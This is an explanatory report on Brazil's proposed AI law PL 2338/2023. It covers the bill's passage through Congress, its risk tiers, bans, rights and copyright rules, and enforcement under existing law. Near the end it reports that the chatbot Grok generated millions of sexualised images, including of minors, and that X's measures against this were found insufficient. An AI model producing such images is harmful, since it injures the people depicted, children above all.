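# Brazil's AI Bill, National AI Plans and Position on Global AI Governance

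## How the AI bill was written and why it has not become law

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence, but Congress is considering a bill for one, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or "bill"), also called the *marco legal da IA* (AI legal framework). The bill would classify uses of AI by risk, prohibit a few, set obligations for others and give rights to people affected by automated decisions. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, and it has been with the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. It is still awaiting a vote there, according to the latest reports, including Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (19 November 2026).

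A federal bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress. The house where it starts sends its text to the other, and if the second house changes anything, the first decides whether to accept the changes. The president then signs the bill or vetoes all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto. This bill began in the Senate, so any changes the Chamber makes have to go back there, which accounts for much of the delay in 2026.

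### From principles to rights and risks

An earlier bill, PL 21/2020, was the first AI bill to pass either house. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed it, and the Chamber passed it by a wide margin in September 2021. Senator Eduardo Gomes later summarised it as ten articles of foundations, principles and guidelines. Critics in law faculties and digital-rights groups objected that it listed values without giving anyone the means to enforce them. They objected most strongly to its liability rule. Unless another law provided otherwise, a person harmed by an AI system would have had to prove that its developer or operator was at fault, which is hard for someone who cannot see how the system works.

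The Senate did not take up that text. In 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists, CJSUBIA, to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who drafts the text the others vote on. The commission held public hearings with dozens of specialists that spring and approved its final report on 1 December (Senado Federal, 2022).

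Its draft started from the rights of affected people and scaled the duties of companies and public bodies to the risk of each use. It also reversed PL 21/2020 on liability. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be liable for damage whether or not they were at fault, and for other systems the law would presume fault unless the defendant disproved it. Pacheco filed the draft under his own name in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023.

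### What the Senate changed in 2024

A temporary committee, CTIA, then revised the bill, with Carlos Viana as chair and Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes belongs to the Liberal Party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government quietly backed the work for most of the process. By late November 2024 the committee had existed for 470 days, extended its term five times and gone through 149 amendments, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Congresso em Foco reported in *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024) that Viana had called off a July vote on his own authority and wanted to wait for the municipal elections in October.

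The defeat of an earlier bill, PL 2630/2020, influenced these talks. Known as the "fake news bill", it would have given social networks duties over the content they carry. The Senate passed it in 2020, but in the Chamber, Google and other platforms campaigned publicly against it, and the Bolsonarist right attacked it as censorship. Arthur Lira, then the Chamber's president, pulled it from the agenda in May 2023 because it lacked the votes, and he abandoned the text in April 2024. Some clauses of the AI bill raised the same dispute, because recommendation feeds run on AI. During the final negotiations, the communications researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins wrote in Brasil de Fato that the platforms and parts of the Bolsonarist right were attacking those clauses.

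Industry had a longer list. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) joined the technology companies in asking for lighter duties and, Valente and Martins wrote, also wanted the protections for workers out. Economic ministries entered the talks late and shifted the government's position towards a weaker text. The version that Gomes read out on 28 November gave these groups much of what they wanted:

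- Developers would no longer have to make a preliminary risk assessment of every system. It became a voluntary good practice.
- Private, non-commercial use fell outside the law, and so did research and development before a system reaches the market. Senators Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira had proposed amendments to this effect.
- Large-scale deployment stopped counting towards a high-risk label. Senator Izalci Lucas had argued for this, and Gomes agreed that nearly all AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion would have caught too many.
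- Most of the article on labour went, including measures against mass dismissals and a right to human review of automated decisions about workers.

Gomes rejected one request from opponents, who wanted the list of high-risk uses closed so that regulators could not add to it. He argued that a fixed list would give an unfair advantage to firms whose risky uses were not on it, but he required regulators to give reasons for each addition.

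Two points still divided government and opposition on 3 December, so Gomes gave the sides 48 hours to reach a deal, which they did on 5 December. He adopted amendments by Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas and removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list. The deleted clause would have covered content recommendation by services such as Google and Facebook, and it had been the main target of what Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) called intense lobbying by big tech. Gomes also removed harm to "information integrity" and the democratic process as a reason for regulators to label new systems high-risk, and cut an article that would have required developers of generative AI to assess such harms before a commercial launch.

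His stated reason, in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), was that the platform clause was too generic and put free expression at risk. This objection is somewhat convincing against the clause as written, but less so against a narrower amendment that Gomes rejected at the same meeting. That amendment would have covered large-scale content distribution only by services open to minors or affecting their rights. He answered that the bill already protected children by banning AI made to produce sexual abuse material, but that ban does not address what a feed recommends to teenagers.

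Opinions differed on how much the deal weakened the bill. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, told reporters that the senators had dropped only a "somewhat confusing" provision. André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital-rights groups, said in the same Brasil de Fato report that the cuts watered the bill down but might change little in practice, since information integrity remained among its general foundations. That seems to understate the effect of the cuts, because a regulator could have enforced the deleted clauses, while a general foundation only guides interpretation.

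The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December by symbolic vote, which does not record individual positions. Three senators, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão, spoke against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*, so later press accounts of a unanimous vote are mistaken. Singers and actors who had lobbied for the copyright clauses attended. In committee, Gomes had thanked an unusual set of backers: the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, private health care, broadcasters and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. By then even CNI had declared "convergence" with the text, though with reservations.

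### The Chamber's hearings and the arguments made there

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee to consider the Senate's compromise instead of putting it straight to a vote. The committee first met on 20 May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, *Regulação da IA avança*, 2025). Canziani had been the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020, the bill that the Senate's text replaced.

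The committee had held 12 hearings by 30 September, and the research group Data Privacy Brasil followed all of them. Its report, *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), leaves out the first hearing, which dealt only with the work plan, and sorts the invited speakers at the other 11 by sector. The private sector supplied 33.1%, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and academia 15%, which add up to 97.4%. The first three figures are plain averages of the shares at each hearing, and the same calculation for academia gives 17.6%, so the published 15% looks like an error. These averages give a hearing with five speakers the same weight as one with eight.

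The mix of guests varied widely between hearings. Companies made up two thirds of the guests invited to discuss national competitiveness, and none came from civil society or universities. Civil society held 80% of the places at the second hearing on generative AI and copyright. The overall balance may have been less even than it looks, since some groups registered as civil society may not have been independent of corporate interests. Rodrigues and colleagues call this question relevant but did not examine it.

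The companies argued first that the law would cover too many different uses of AI for a single definition to work. A medical scanner and a shopping assistant may both run on AI but share no significant risks, so one definition would cover either too little or too much, and each sector's own regulator is better placed to judge. They also said that compliance costs money for firms of every size, and that large foreign companies can absorb the cost more easily than a Brazilian start-up can. They therefore asked for a "safe harbour", under which a firm that adopts recognised international technical standards would be presumed to comply with the law.

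Civil-society groups answered that the harms already existed and that voluntary measures had not stopped them. Fernandes, interviewed in Brasil de Fato before the Senate vote, said police facial recognition exposes Black Brazilians to wrongful suspicion because the data it draws on represent them poorly. He also cited the American risk-scoring tool Compas, whose score a Wisconsin judge used in sentencing Eric Loomis, a Black man, to six years in prison in 2013. He considered good practices useful but thought cases like these called for obligations. Speakers in the Chamber also argued that the 1988 constitution puts fundamental rights above economic interests, so a law cannot trade those rights for growth.

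University researchers spoke mostly about infrastructure. One idea new to Congress was public computing capacity that start-ups and small companies could share. Some specialists wanted separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products companies build on them, comparing the models to engines and the products to cars. Valente and Martins had made the most developed academic argument about the law itself. They held that any list of dangerous uses quickly becomes outdated, and that a law regulators cannot extend would be outdated from the start.

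Gomes had described the underlying difficulty to the Senate as the Collingridge dilemma: regulating a technology early may stifle it, but waiting may allow irreparable damage. Evidence of how much regulation hinders innovation and market entry would help settle the matter, but the hearings produced little. Rodrigues and colleagues assert that there is no sign of well-designed regulation harming innovation, but they are summarizing testimony and give no data for the claim. They also report companies' warnings about barriers to entry without figures. The debate in Congress has been about uses, markets and rights, and none of the topics they list concerns slowing or halting the development of the most powerful systems, as PauseAI, an international campaign with a Brazilian branch, asks.

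The committee then toured the regions to hear about successful uses of AI. Ribeiro had said there would be a vote in 2025, but the year ended without one. Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) expected the lack of an AI law to set Congress against the courts during the 2026 election.

The Senate bill would create the SIA, a network of regulators with the data protection authority, the ANPD, at its centre. Under Article 61 of the constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create federal executive bodies. A senator wrote this one, so a court could strike down the SIA on that ground even if both houses approved the bill and the president signed it. To fix this, Lula sent Congress a companion bill on 8 December 2025 that would set up the system, which left the Chamber with two texts to reconcile. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a document of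 the Brazilian bar institute, IAB Nacional, examines the companion bill.

### The Supreme Court and Washington

In June 2025, while the deputies were holding hearings, the Supreme Federal Court (STF), the country's highest court, ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 of the 2014 internet law was partly unconstitutional. Under that article, platforms were liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. Since the ruling, they can be liable for ignoring a private notice of illegal content, though offences against a person's honour still require a court order. They must act on the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse or incitement to terrorism, without waiting for a notice. The court imposed part of what Congress had refused to enact in PL 2630/2020.

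The United States objected within weeks. President Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in a letter of 9 July 2025, citing the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social networks. Days later the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301, the statute that lets the US government retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. Brazil's treatment of digital trade was among the practices under investigation.

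This pressure meant that any new obligation the AI bill placed on American technology companies could harm Brazil's trade. The dispute also strengthened those who wanted Brazil to depend less on foreign suppliers. Rodrigues and colleagues found that sovereignty was a constant theme of the hearings and attributed this partly to recent geopolitical events. Motta, however, gave a domestic reason when he postponed the vote.

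### The delays of 2026

In early June 2026 Ribeiro argued for a "living law" on AI at a conference in Lisbon (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). On 9 June Motta ruled out an immediate vote because Ribeiro's text was still unfinished and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). This caution made sense because the Senate could undo the Chamber's changes. Ribeiro asked for priority for tax incentives for data centres but declined to put them in his text, which kept one dispute out of the bill (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026).

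It was hard to reach an agreement with the Senate because its president, Davi Alcolumbre, had fallen out with Lula. In November 2025 Lula had nominated Jorge Messias to the STF instead of Pacheco, the AI bill's author, whom Alcolumbre preferred. At the end of June 2026 Alcolumbre helped the government by postponing a pension measure for health workers that would have cost an estimated R$30 billion over ten years. He used the occasion to complain of attacks on him by "authorities of the Republic", according to Correio Braziliense's *Fôlego ao governo, com críticas* (2026). How much the quarrel delayed the AI bill can only be inferred, but a deal between the houses needed Alcolumbre's goodwill.

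By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) argues that this left companies with no general law but with strict and immediate demands from the electoral court. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

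Lula won re-election in the run-off of 25 October against Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. The incoming Congress is further to the right than the present one, which gave the government a reason to hurry. On 12 November, *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos* (Verenicz, 2026) listed the government's main efforts as online betting, a debt-relief programme and the regulation of big tech. The government was seeking the support of Motta and Alcolumbre for votes by December. A week later, the Jornal de Brasília report included AI among the year-end priorities. By 25 November, the government had less than a month of sittings left to get through eight economic bills, according to *Governo ainda tem 8 projetos econômicos para aprovar até dezembro* (Fontes, 2026).

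The Chamber passed another technology bill, PL 4675/2025 on competition in digital markets, before the AI bill. It would let Cade, the antitrust authority, designate the largest platforms as systemically relevant and impose special obligations on them, with a new digital-markets unit to do the work. The Chamber had granted the bill urgency on 18 March 2026, which allowed it to skip the committees (Digital Policy Alert, *Urgency request for Bill on systemic relevance in digital markets*, 2026). Its rapporteur, Aliel Machado, later shortened each designation from ten years to six and allowed a review of Cade's decisions after two years, according to MLex's *Brazil’s digital markets bill advances in Congress with modifications* (2026).

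Deputies and companies resisted this bill too, but the Chamber passed it in early December and sent it to the Senate. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) described its aim as stopping large platforms from favouring their own products. It could apply to Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (The Rio Times, 2026). Such competition rules do not regulate the content of posts, which probably helped the bill pass, because the issue of speech had stopped PL 2630/2020 and nearly stopped the AI bill in the Senate.

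If the Chamber does not vote on the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, before the legislature ends on 31 January 2027, the bill and its companion will carry over to the next legislature. The Chamber archives most unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but its standing orders exempt those that came from the Senate or the president. The special committee would expire with the legislature, as all temporary committees do. The next president of the Chamber would then have to decide whether to appoint another committee and rapporteur or take the text straight to the floor. Any changes would go to the Senate, where two thirds of the seats were up for election in October.

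## What the bill would require

The Chamber has not replaced the Senate's text, so that text is still the best guide to what companies would have to do. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December 2024 contains the full bill. The committee made its last changes two days later, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The full Senate then changed only the wording of Article 44, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). This section uses the article numbers from the 3 December text, and some between 31 and 61 may have shifted since, because the committee deleted Article 31.

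### Scope and the first assessment

The bill covers any machine-based system that infers from data how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (Article 4). It places duties on developers, who build a system or have one built; distributors, who pass it on; and deployers, who use it in their own name. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the developer's duties (Article 18). Some senators wanted to remove changes of purpose from this rule, but Gomes replied that a new purpose can raise the risk by itself.

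Article 1 exempts private use, research before launch, systems solely for national defence, and services that only store or transport data. Research before launch must still follow consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law, and a company that tests a system in real conditions must also follow the AI law.

A company then has to work out which risk tier its system belongs to. It can do this with a voluntary preliminary assessment (Article 12), which counts in its favour if it later faces a fine and may give it priority in conformity checks. A company that skips the assessment still has the same duties, because the tier depends on what the system does. The ANPD can reclassify a system after hearing the company, and a sector regulator can demand an assessment. A company that disputes a high-risk label has to attach an assessment to its petition (Article 16).

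### Prohibited uses

Article 13 bans the development, deployment and use of AI for these purposes:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, including by exploiting their vulnerabilities
- assessing people's traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit or repeat a crime
- producing or spreading child sexual abuse material
- universal scoring of citizens by public authorities to decide access to goods, services and policies, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate
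- autonomous weapons, which the bill defines as systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them
- remote biometric identification in real time in public spaces, with four exceptions

The ban on assessing criminal risk would cover tools like Compas, the American system that Fernandes cited. The ban conflicts with the high-risk list in Article 14, which lets administrative authorities use profiles of individuals to predict offences, so a court would probably have to decide what the ban covers.

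The text that the Senate passed bans AI weapons outright, whereas Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) had called an earlier draft "surprisingly permissive" on weapons. But Article 1 exempts national defence from the whole law, so the ban would apply to police forces and private companies but probably not to the armed forces, the most likely users. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposed making the defence exemption subject to due process and to the law's own principles, as the LGPD does. This would not extend the ban to the military, but courts could apply those principles, including effective human oversight, to military uses of AI.

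The first exception allows live biometric identification in criminal investigations if a judge authorises it beforehand, there are reasonable signs that the person took part, no other proof is available, and the offence is not minor. Authorities may also use it to find victims and missing people, respond to a grave and imminent threat to life, catch people in the act of committing crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, recapture fugitives, and carry out arrest warrants.

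The exception for warrants is the broadest, since a camera can find a wanted person only by scanning everyone who passes. The Senate kept the exceptions despite Coalizão Direitos na Rede's objections to police facial recognition. It added conditions, but these limit what police do with a match more than how many people the cameras scan. Each use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and an official must review the system's inference. Public bodies must also do an impact assessment before using a system, and stop using it if they cannot substantially reduce its risks (Article 23).

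### High-risk uses and their duties

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses of AI. They include selecting and assessing students, hiring and managing workers, deciding who gets essential public or private services, and ranking emergency calls. The list also covers state uses such as helping judges establish facts and apply the law, police searches of large datasets for patterns of behaviour, and border control. Emotion recognition is also listed, as are self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and critical infrastructure where they pose a relevant risk to people. A system is not considered high-risk if it does not influence the result or performs only a narrow procedural task.

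Regulators can add uses after public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis. Their criteria include discriminatory bias, effects on vulnerable groups and how reversible the harm is (Article 15). But they would find it hard to add recommendation feeds. On 5 December the committee inserted Article 77, based on an amendment under which only a specific law may regulate online content where free expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. Harm to children's development remains among the Article 15 criteria, but even so, regulators might not be able to add a feed aimed at teenagers.

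The developer of a high-risk system must test its safety, log how it operates, take measures against discriminatory bias and give deployers the information they need. The deployer must document its own tests and the degree of human oversight, and check the results for accuracy and discrimination (Article 18). The bill requires reasonable efforts to meet all these duties, and it protects trade secrets.

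The most demanding duty is the algorithmic impact assessment (Articles 25 to 28). Before launch, the developer or deployer must describe the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that would reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The company must send the assessment to the sector regulator and update it at least whenever the system changes significantly. If an unexpected risk appears later, the company must immediately alert the regulator and the other firms in the supply chain. The assessment's conclusions, excluding trade secrets, go into a public database. A company that must also prepare a data protection impact report can do both together.

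Article 25 lets both the ANPD and the sector regulators set criteria for these assessments and decide how often companies must update them. Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber to take the procedural rules away from sector regulators, which would spare companies conflicting instructions. The argument for leaving the rules with sector regulators is that each knows its own field best, as companies said at the hearings.

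Lawyers and industry worried more about the total burden. Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Parecer* on an earlier draft warned that excessive regulation could block innovation. The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), wanted clear rules that promote innovation, but also said that the lack of a law creates legal uncertainty. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argued that companies must work against discrimination from the design stage, or their systems will perpetuate and worsen it. The Senate's compromise keeps the duties but lets regulators lighten them for small firms, start-ups, open standards and projects of public interest. Regulators would also run sandboxes, where firms can test new products for a limited time under relaxed rules, with priority for small companies. The cost of compliance is hard to estimate because the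 bill leaves much of the detail to rules regulators have yet to write.

### Rights of affected people

Article 5 would give everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk tier, the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to have their personal data protected, and to be free from unlawful discrimination, which includes having biased results corrected. For high-risk systems, Article 6 would add the right to have a decision, recommendation or prediction explained, to contest it and ask for a review, and to have a human review it. Explanations would have to be free and in plain language, and the ANPD would set the deadlines.

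The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Article 8 also waives human oversight where it is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the company uses effective alternatives. A firm that handles a million applications could argue that the volume alone makes oversight disproportionate. But the right to review would partly make up for what the Senate cut from the labour clauses, because dismissal is on the high-risk list and Article 6 would apply to it.

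Data Privacy Brasil wants the bill to give everyone the right to refuse the use of their personal data for training AI. The LGPD already lets people object to some uses of their data. The group says this has had little effect because companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta changed their terms of use to make training on user data the default.

### General-purpose and generative models

The bill defines a general-purpose system as one trained on large-scale data that can do many different tasks, including some its developer did not plan for. Developers of these systems and of generative AI have separate duties (Articles 29 to 33). The preliminary assessment is compulsory for them and must cover "systemic risk", which Article 4 defines as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights.

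If a model carries systemic risk, its developer has to do the following before a commercial launch:

- describe the model and document its tests for foreseeable risks
- record the risks that it could not mitigate
- use only data that it collected and processed lawfully, and publish a summary of the training data
- design the model to use less energy and fewer resources
- write technical documentation that other companies can understand

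These duties also apply to free and open-source models. Three senators wanted the rules on general-purpose and generative systems to cover only high-risk systems. Gomes answered that the text already limited those rules to models with systemic risk.

The duties would only partly cover dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a loss of human control. Fundamental rights include the right to life, so a regulator could read the definition to cover these dangers. But the definition does not mention capabilities or set a threshold, whereas the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer would have to document any risk it could not mitigate, but Article 30 would not stop it from launching the model. And since the bill exempts development before launch, these duties would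 not apply while a company trained and tested a dangerous model in the laboratory.

Regulators would have more power once something went wrong. Companies would have to report serious incidents, including risks to life and failures of critical infrastructure (Article 42). They would also have to report grave harm to information integrity and the democratic process, although the committee removed these from the criteria for high risk. Regulators could suspend a system's development, supply or operation as a penalty, and could take preventive measures where there was a risk of irreparable harm (Article 50).

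Generative systems must attach an identifier to synthetic content so that people can check where it came from (Article 19). In works of art and entertainment, this notice can appear in the credits or metadata if there is no risk of spreading false information. Data Privacy Brasil said the bill lacks tools against disinformation, such as mandatory labelling. Article 19 partly provides such labelling, but viewers may not see an identifier in the metadata.

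### Regulators, fines and liability

The SIA would divide supervision between the ANPD and the existing sector regulators, with no hierarchy between them (Article 45). The ANPD would issue binding general rules on transparency, impact assessments and incident reports, and could order audits of high-risk systems. Sector regulators would decide which systems in their fields are high-risk, write the specific rules and punish violations. In sectors with no regulator, the ANPD would do all of this itself (Article 47). Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus objected that this concentrated too much power in one body. Gomes kept the rule, saying it filled a gap, and clarified that it applies only where no sector regulator exists.

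Two other bodies would support the regulators. CRIA, a permanent council for regulatory cooperation, would draft guidelines and work with civil society. CECIA, a committee of experts and scientists, would give technical guidance. Senator Laércio Oliveira asked for three seats in the SIA for business confederations, but Gomes refused because the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors. Cade could order access to the training data of high-risk systems if it finds concrete signs of anticompetitive conduct. Lula's companion bill would give the SIA a firmer constitutional basis.

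Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the system. For a prohibited system, the minimum is a fine and, for companies, a partial or total suspension of activities. The maximum fine is unclear because the 3 December wording of Article 50 is garbled. It mentions both R$50 million per infringement and 2% of a company's or group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. This could mean 2% capped at R$50 million, as in the LGPD, or whichever amount is higher. The law firm Dannemann Siemsen describes the maximum as R$50 million or 2% of turnover in Marcasur's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, which does not settle which reading is correct.

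The Senate also dropped the jurists' special liability rules for AI. Consumers would sue under the consumer code, which generally does not require proof of fault, and other victims under the civil code (Articles 35 and 36). A judge would have to shift the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes proof excessively hard (Article 37). This addresses the main complaint against PL 21/2020, although a victim who is not a consumer could still lose to a company that proves it took proper care.

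### The rules applied to a CV-screening tool

Suppose a retail chain with annual revenue of R$4 billion, excluding taxes, buys a tool that ranks 1,000 job applicants and passes the top 200 to its recruiters. Half of the applicants are women, but the tool passes only 50 of them, or 10%, compared with 30% of the men.

Screening job applicants is on the bill's high-risk list. The exception for narrow procedural tasks would not apply to this tool, because it influences which applicants reach a recruiter. It would apply to a tool that only converted CVs to a single format. The bill would require an impact assessment before launch. The chain would also have to check the tool's results for discrimination, which should reveal that men are three times as likely as women to get through.

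The chain must tell applicants that they are dealing with AI. A rejected candidate asks for an explanation and learns that the tool marked her down for a two-year gap in employment. She can contest the result, arguing that this criterion disadvantages mothers, and ask for a person to review her application. Under Article 4, an apparently neutral criterion with such an effect is indirect discrimination if it is abusive or unlawful. If the chain refuses, she can complain to the regulator, probably the ANPD, or go to court, alone or in a collective action. She would have a good case for shifting the burden of proof, since she cannot see how the tool ranked everyone else.

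Two per cent of R$4 billion is R$80 million, so the chain's maximum fine for each infringement would be R$50 million if that figure is a ceiling, and R$80 million if the higher amount applies. The difference is greater for small firms. If the tool's developer has revenue of R$20 million, its maximum would be R$400,000 on the first reading and R$50 million, or two and a half times its revenue, on the second. When setting a fine, the regulator would also have to weigh the gravity of the case and the company's good faith and financial position.

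### Copyright and payment for training data

Articles 62 to 66 cover the protected works that developers use to build AI. Under Article 62, a developer would have to publish a summary of those works on an accessible website but could withhold trade secrets.

Research bodies, museums, public archives, libraries and educational institutions could mine works without permission (Article 63). They would need lawful access to the works and a non-commercial purpose. They could use only what they needed, and their use could not compete with the works' normal exploitation. The exception would not cover institutions with ties to for-profit AI suppliers, so a company could not use it to collect data through a research arm.

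In all other cases, rights holders could forbid the use of their works (Article 64). If they did so after training, the developer could still owe damages. Because developers use works on such a large scale, an amendment published by the Senado Federal would have let rights holders refuse work by work and through automated processes, but Gomes's text has no such clause.

A developer that uses protected works commercially would have to pay for them (Article 65). Rights holders could negotiate directly or through collective societies, or choose to charge nothing. The bill sets no rate, but the payment must be reasonable and proportionate, and must reflect the developer's size and how far the system's output competes with the original works. Only rights holders who live in Brazil, or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection, would be paid. An American novelist could forbid the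 use of their work, but would not be paid for it unless the United States offered Brazilians a similar right.

Artists and publishers had campaigned for such clauses. Groups from film, publishing, drama, journalism and other fields asked senators to protect them against the loss of their rights, in a letter published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), a record industry association. Its president, Paulo Rosa, said creators welcome AI that helps human artists but reject tools that replace them. In slides that the Câmara dos Deputados published in September 2025, the Ministry of Culture argued that dropping the chapter would burden companies and make AI development in Brazil unviable. Existing copyright law requires prior authorisation for most uses of a work, so without special rules developers could need permission each time.

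The opposing view is that training analyses works and does not compete with them. Mecias de Jesus's *Emenda* would have deleted the duty to pay and let developers use protected works if their main aim was not to reproduce the works and they did not generally share copies. In other slides from the Câmara dos Deputados, a director of the technology institute ITS argued that developers can train their models abroad without paying, which would leave Brazil with neither the payments nor competitive models of its own. This problem is serious for Brazilian start-ups, which are less able than multinationals to move their training elsewhere. The director proposed free text and data mining, with licences and a right to opt out for other training.

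The same slides noted that a rights holder is not always the author, so the money might go to a publisher or record company. The ministry's own proposals would address this by barring creators from waiving or transferring their right to payment. They would also help some start-ups by limiting payment for training to generative systems.

The research exception is also disputed. A presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados argued that it breaches the "three-step test" in the Berne Convention and the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which requires that an exception be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably harm the rights holder. The bill's conditions largely follow the second and third steps, but it is less clear that they meet the first, because many kinds of institution could use works for any stage of AI development. By contrast,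 Luca Schirru asked in *Audiência Pública* why the exception leaves out journalism.

The Chamber may still delete the whole section on copyright, a possibility the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros examines in *Indicação 76/2026* (2026). Developers would then have no new duty to disclose or pay, but the courts would have to decide under the 1998 copyright law whether developers may train on protected works without permission.

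## AI rules already in force: personal data, elections, courts and policing

While the Chamber considers the bill, older laws give several public bodies power over AI. The ANPD applies the general data protection law (LGPD) to companies that train AI on personal data. The electoral court (TSE) writes rules for AI in campaigns, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ) writes them for AI in the courts. Police have the fewest rules to follow, although facial recognition has led to more than 2,000 arrests in Bahia and the city of São Paulo alone.

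### Personal data and the Meta case

The LGPD covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting posts to train a model, although it does not mention AI training. The company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or its own "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest allows the company to use data without asking, provided that it respects people's rights and legitimate expectations, but it is not enough for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions.

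Under Article 20, anyone can ask for a review of a decision that a computer made alone and that affects their interests, such as a refusal of credit. The company must explain its criteria, and if it withholds them as trade secrets, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. The review need not involve a person, because President Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement for human review in 2019. Article 6 of the AI bill would partly restore that requirement for high-risk systems.

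The ANPD can order a company to stop using data and can fine it up to R$50 million per infringement. A privacy policy that took effect on 26 June 2024 allowed Meta to train its generative AI on users' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance, Congresso em Foco reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil* gives the daily fine as about US$9,000.

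FPF's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the authority's reasons. People who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on those posts. Photos and texts can also reveal sensitive facts. Meta had told European users about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of it only from its privacy pages, and they had to take eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The policy also did not explain how the training would serve the best interests of children, which the LGPD requires.

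Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority kept the ban because Meta had promised changes without saying when it would make them, but gave the company five more working days to submit a plan. On 30 August the authority lifted the ban, except for the data of under-18s. Meta had agreed to notify users at least 30 days before training began, make it easier for people with or without an account to opt out, and replace identifying details with pseudonyms early in training.

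The fine could hardly have worried Meta, since 59 days of it would have come to less than R$3 million. The order to stop mattered more, because it kept Brazilian data out of Meta's models until the company changed its practices. But the ANPD did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify AI training. FPF also notes that the ANPD left unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the order, and what would happen to any such data.

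The LGPD applies only when personal data is involved. For example, the ANPD could not use it to stop a company from releasing a model that helps people write malware unless the company had also misused personal data.

### Grok and the ANPD's capacity

The ANPD's main AI case of 2026 concerned Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X. Grok had generated millions of sexualised images, including thousands of images of minors, according to Dias (2026), in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*. On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer secretariat, Senacon, jointly asked X to act. The measures they requested included setting up a procedure within 30 days to find and remove such images, and an impact assessment of Grok, according to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*.

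X said it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, but the authorities found users could still make the images, TRT World reported. X also argued that its Brazilian subsidiary, its parent company and xAI were separate legal entities. On 11 February the three bodies found X's measures insufficient, gave it five days to comply and required monthly reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*.

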